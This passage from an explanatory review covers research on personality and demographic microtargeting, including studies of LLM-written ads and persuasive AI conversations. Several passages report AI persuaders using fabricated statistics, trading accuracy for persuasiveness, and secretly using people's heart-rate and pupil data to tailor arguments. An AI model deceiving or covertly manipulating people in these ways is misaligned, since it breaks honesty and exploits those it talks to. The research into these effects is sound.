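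The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. It was also measured by opinions given in a survey, not by votes. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that a company selling widgets learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed. The experiment is encouraging evidence for microtargeting, but the targeting that worked needed only the kind of information already in a voter file.

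### Two reviews that seem to disagree

In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) pooled 41 studies of its two steps, inferring personality from digital footprints and tailoring messages to it. They found that footprints predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behavior. Once they controlled for flaws in design and evaluation, the combined effect of the two steps was close to zero. Most earlier estimates of how well footprints predict personality were higher than 5%, a difference the reviewers attribute largely to method. The accuracy researchers reported depended more on how carefully they had designed a study than on which model or data they had used.

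When a behavior is rare, even a very small correlation can matter in practice. In the beauty campaign, matched ads sold 54% more than mismatched ones, yet the correlation between seeing a matched ad and buying something was about .002, which any reviewer would call negligible. The correlation was this small because almost nobody buys anything after seeing an ad, even a profitable one. A company with a million customers to reach might still reasonably care about the effect.

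Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, reached a more favorable conclusion from 53 experiments. Personalized ads generally improved people's attitudes and intentions to act more than generic ads did. The experiments had more than 11,000 participants, and the average effect was modest, according to MediaCat UK's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*.

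The two reviews mostly cover different things. Yeo and colleagues count the use of someone's name, location or browsing history as personalization. An ad for hiking boots suits someone who has been searching for them whatever their personality, so the advertiser doesn't have to infer it. Yeo and colleagues found that personalized ads worked because people saw them as relevant, and that ads using real personal data did better than ones participants only imagined receiving. The main outcomes in their review were attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behavior, which Perla and colleagues found hard to change. So personalized advertising can work reasonably well while personality targeting adds almost nothing. Personalization may not help in politics, though, since it gave no advantage in the political and charity ads that Yeo and colleagues reviewed.

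### How wrong guesses shrink the effect

A little arithmetic shows why the two steps together do so much worse than either seems to do alone. Suppose that people who score one standard deviation below average on an extraversion questionnaire prefer the museum's quiet ad to its Friday night ad by 0.25 standard deviations of attitude. That number is an assumption, and a fairly generous one. The museum doesn't have their questionnaires, so it uses scores inferred from Likes. If those scores explain 5% of the variance, they correlate with the real ones at √0.05, or about .22. People whose inferred score is one standard deviation below average will then, on average, really be only 0.22 below it. Their expected preference for the quiet ad shrinks in proportion:

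effect for the inferred trait = effect for the measured trait × r = 0.25 × 0.22 ≈ 0.06

More accurate inference would help, but even the best figure reported for Likes would lose almost half of the effect:

| Accuracy of the inferred score | r | Effect that remains from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average trait from Likes, 2015 study | .56 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion from Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | .40 | 0.10 |
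| Average in a 2020 review of digital footprints | .30 | 0.08 |
| Perla and colleagues | .22 | 0.06 |

The calculation assumes that preference for the quiet ad changes in proportion to a person's distance from average on the scale. It also assumes that the inferred score predicts the response to the ad only because it reflects the trait. The second assumption is doubtful, because *Stargate* fans may differ from party-lovers in age, income or taste as well as in shyness, and an ad might suit them for any of those reasons. Targeting by Likes could then do better than 0.06, but the gain would come from those other differences rather than from introversion.

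## Tests of messages and conversations written by AI

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers began testing whether ads written by LLMs persuade people. Most of these tests ran in online surveys, which avoid divergent delivery. But the surveys mostly measure what people say right after reading a message, and seldom what they buy or how they vote.

### Ads written for a personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. They gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT one-sentence instructions, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". For introverts, they replaced "extraverted and enthusiastic" with "reserved and quiet". They left out neuroticism because a message written for calm people tends to appeal to anxious people too.

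In the first sub-study, 120 people compared the two ads for each trait and rated which they preferred on a scale. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, preference shifted 0.40 standard deviations toward the extraverted ad. When the researchers repeated this with 471 people, the shift was 0.29. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted which ad people preferred, but agreeableness did not in either sample. This is an easy test for matching because people compared matched ads directly with mismatched ones and gave only their opinion of the ads.

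Across all seven sub-studies, the researchers tested 33 effects. Thirty were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. But the 33 include both easy and hard tests, and the results depended on the measure.

In one sub-study, 192 people saw four iPhone ads in turn and said after each how much they would pay for the phone. For every standard deviation of extraversion, people offered $33 more after the extraverted ad. But people who see several ads for the same phone can compare them, which customers rarely do. In the preregistered Study 3c, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one politician's speech about climate action. They still rated matched messages as more effective, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both cases. The effects on what they would pay for the phone and donate to the politician were 0.04 and 0.08,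 neither distinguishable from zero. These estimates are imprecise, so matching could still have a modest effect on spending.

Study 4, which came closest to how a company would use the technology, compared personalized ads with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. For each person, ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers, tailored to the trait on which that person was furthest from average. It wrote the generic ads from the same prompt with the personality information left out. In a comparison of only the first ad each person saw for each product, people shown a personalized Rome ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those shown a generic one, and were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, the gains were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was statistically significant.

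The researchers suggest that a trip gives an ad more to tailor than a shoe does, because the ad can feature different activities. Their instructions to ChatGPT also differed, naming the trait for Rome but describing the customer for the sneakers. Some people therefore received a shoe ad written for someone "disorganized and careless", which may have made the sneaker ads less persuasive.

Even the Rome result is close to a best case, because the scores came from a 30-question personality test. If the scores had been inferred from Likes, at a correlation of .3, less than a third of the $117 would probably remain. The generic ad was also a weak comparison, because it came from a one-line request for "a short ad".

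Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their openness. They also showed that software could generate and check such ads automatically on a large scale.

### Political messages tailored to demographics

The results were less encouraging when researchers measured attitudes to an issue instead of opinions about a message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes an experiment with 8,587 people. For some participants, a web application passed their answers about themselves to GPT-4, which immediately wrote each of them a message on one of four political issues. Others received a message that GPT-4 had written without any personal information.

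GPT-4's messages were persuasive whether or not they were targeted, and some raised support for a position by as much as 12 percentage points. On average, targeted messages moved people by 4.83 points and generic ones by 6.20. The difference was not significant (P = 0.226), so it doesn't show that targeting backfired. It does limit how much targeting could have helped, since a rough calculation from the P value gives a 95% interval from 3.6 points worse than generic to 0.8 points better. Changing the number or type of personal details made no difference.

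Those details were demographic and political, such as age, education and party. GPT-4 received no personality scores, so the experiment is evidence against microtargeting based on demographics and politics, but only indirect evidence about psychographic microtargeting.

In a letter to the journal, Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, cautioned against treating the result as conclusive evidence that generative AI can't improve personalized persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they had never claimed otherwise. They had tested one model with one style of instruction, and they expected that stronger models or different experiments might find an advantage. The two teams still differ mostly in what they measured. Teeny and Matz's team tailored messages to psychological traits and mainly asked people about the message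 or what they would pay, while Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages to demographics and asked about the issue.

In the interview *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg suggested that either tailoring text to people is a weak strategy in general, or GPT-4 was bad at it, perhaps because LLMs don't reliably reflect the views of narrow demographic groups. The second explanation would fit the earlier success of Tappin and colleagues, whose model had learned from people's responses which ad worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to infer this from a profile. Hackenburg doubted that personality data would help if basic facts about people didn't, but called for more research. He thought an LLM might make better use of information about someone in a longer conversation.

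### Conversations

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested both ideas in May 2024 with two experiments. The topics were immigration (1,862 people) and politics in school classrooms (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person's demographics and politics, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

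Most of the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring was probably smaller than that. A possible reason is that GPT-4's tailored messages differed from the generic ones in wording but made largely the same arguments, according to an analysis of the texts.

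*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favor of tailoring. In the study, 900 people took part in 600 short online debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.

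GPT-4 with the personal facts raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. That is an increase in odds, which is easy to misread. If 30 in 100 people would have reached a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 44 would have done so after debating GPT-4. More importantly, the comparison was with human opponents who had no personal facts. It therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts:

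| Comparison | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with facts vs. humans without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without facts vs. humans without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Humans with facts vs. humans without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with facts vs. GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

Only the last row compares GPT-4 with and without personalization. The original paper reported that difference as significant, with P = 0.04. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and revised the P value to 0.07. They now say that this comparison can't establish whether personalization gave GPT-4 an advantage. Each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 debates, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

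*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still cites the 81.2% figure as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data". That persuader did lack such data, but was also human.

In 2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported a much larger study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 LLMs. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversation. They told the LLM what the person thought about the issue and why, trained LLMs on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political details, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

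On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, making the conversations only about 5% more persuasive. No personalization method added more than 1 point. Telling an LLM to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. However, the methods that made LLMs more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

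Unlike Argyle and colleagues, this team found that conversation worked better than a written message. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a chat with the same model moved them 2.94 points further. This may partly explain why personal data added so little, since even a chatbot with no profile can respond to what someone writes. If Denise tells the museum's chatbot that she hates crowds, it can suggest a quiet Tuesday without estimating her extraversion.

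Other work points to information as the main source of AI's persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attributed AI's advantage over expert persuaders to supplying more information, because AI only tied with coached champion debaters when it was limited to human speed and message length. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reported that in debates, an LLM that personalized its arguments changed people's opinions less than fixed written arguments did. The most persuasive version combined personalization with made-up statistics.

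### Newer tests of ads and donation appeals

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested personality tailoring and general advertising skill separately. In the tailoring test, 400 people rated one-line ads for a made-up phone. GPT-3.5 or human experts had written the ads for people high in openness or neuroticism. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness ad higher than other people did. Their intention to buy, for example, was 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for the others. People high in neuroticism rated GPT-3.5's neuroticism ad slightly lower than other people did, but the differences were not statistically significant. Among people whose personality matched the ad, GPT-3.5's ads scored about as well as the experts' ads.

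The openness result is weaker than it looks, because it compares different people's reactions to the same ad. People high in openness may like new phones more, regardless of the ad. They also gave the human-written openness ad higher scores than other people did.

The second part involved no personal data. The researchers used newer models, including GPT-5, to make ads based on general selling techniques, such as expert endorsement or popularity. Among 800 people who each compared an AI ad with a human one, 59.1% preferred the AI ad. The two parts used different models and measures, so their results can't be used to rank general techniques above tailoring. They do show that better models can also improve the ads that everyone sees, which makes it harder for a tailored ad to do better than a general one.

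This study and the one by Matz, Teeny and colleagues both used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to tailor messages to personality. Current models might do it better, but the newer experiments have mostly tailored messages to things other than personality.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tailored messages by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Unusually, it measured donations of real money, though only 10 cents per person. Participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities, written by GPT-4.5 or by people, and divided the 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Each post was generic, tailored to someone like the reader, or tailored to someone quite different. For example, a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might see an appeal written for an older, conservative, religious man.

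In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones.

The reason the results differed is unclear. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, but new human writers wrote the human posts, personalizing them for people like themselves. That might have improved the human tailoring, although the benefit of personalization did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. Ratings alone would also have been misleading, because readers in the second experiment found GPT-4.5's generic and personalized posts equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, even though personalized posts raised more money than generic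 ones when human and AI posts were combined. GPT-4.5's posts raised more than human ones in both experiments, with 14.2% of the bonus against 12.7% in the first and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second.

A chatbot could also adapt to how someone is reacting at that moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people debate GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these measurements, people rated it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further toward its position on a seven-point scale. The effect is large, but the study was very small, and the chatbot with the data also had extra instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Those instructions might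 have helped even with meaningless data.

### Warning labels and campaign use

Telling people about the tailoring may not protect them from it. In one sub-study by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, some participants learned that AI had written the ads, and others also learned that it had tailored them to different personalities. Neither warning significantly weakened the preference for matched ads, though with 471 people split into three groups, the study could have missed a modest reduction. In the headset experiment, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 after people learned about the sensors. But the warning always came halfway through, so the gap may have shrunk because people were tired of arguing. Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that the warning reduced the effect on people's opinions.

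There is less evidence about how campaigns use these tools. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but their paper came out in June 2026, too early to cover the final months of the US midterm campaign. The reports are not evidence of psychographic microtargeting, because a campaign can hold such conversations without knowing anything about a voter's personality.
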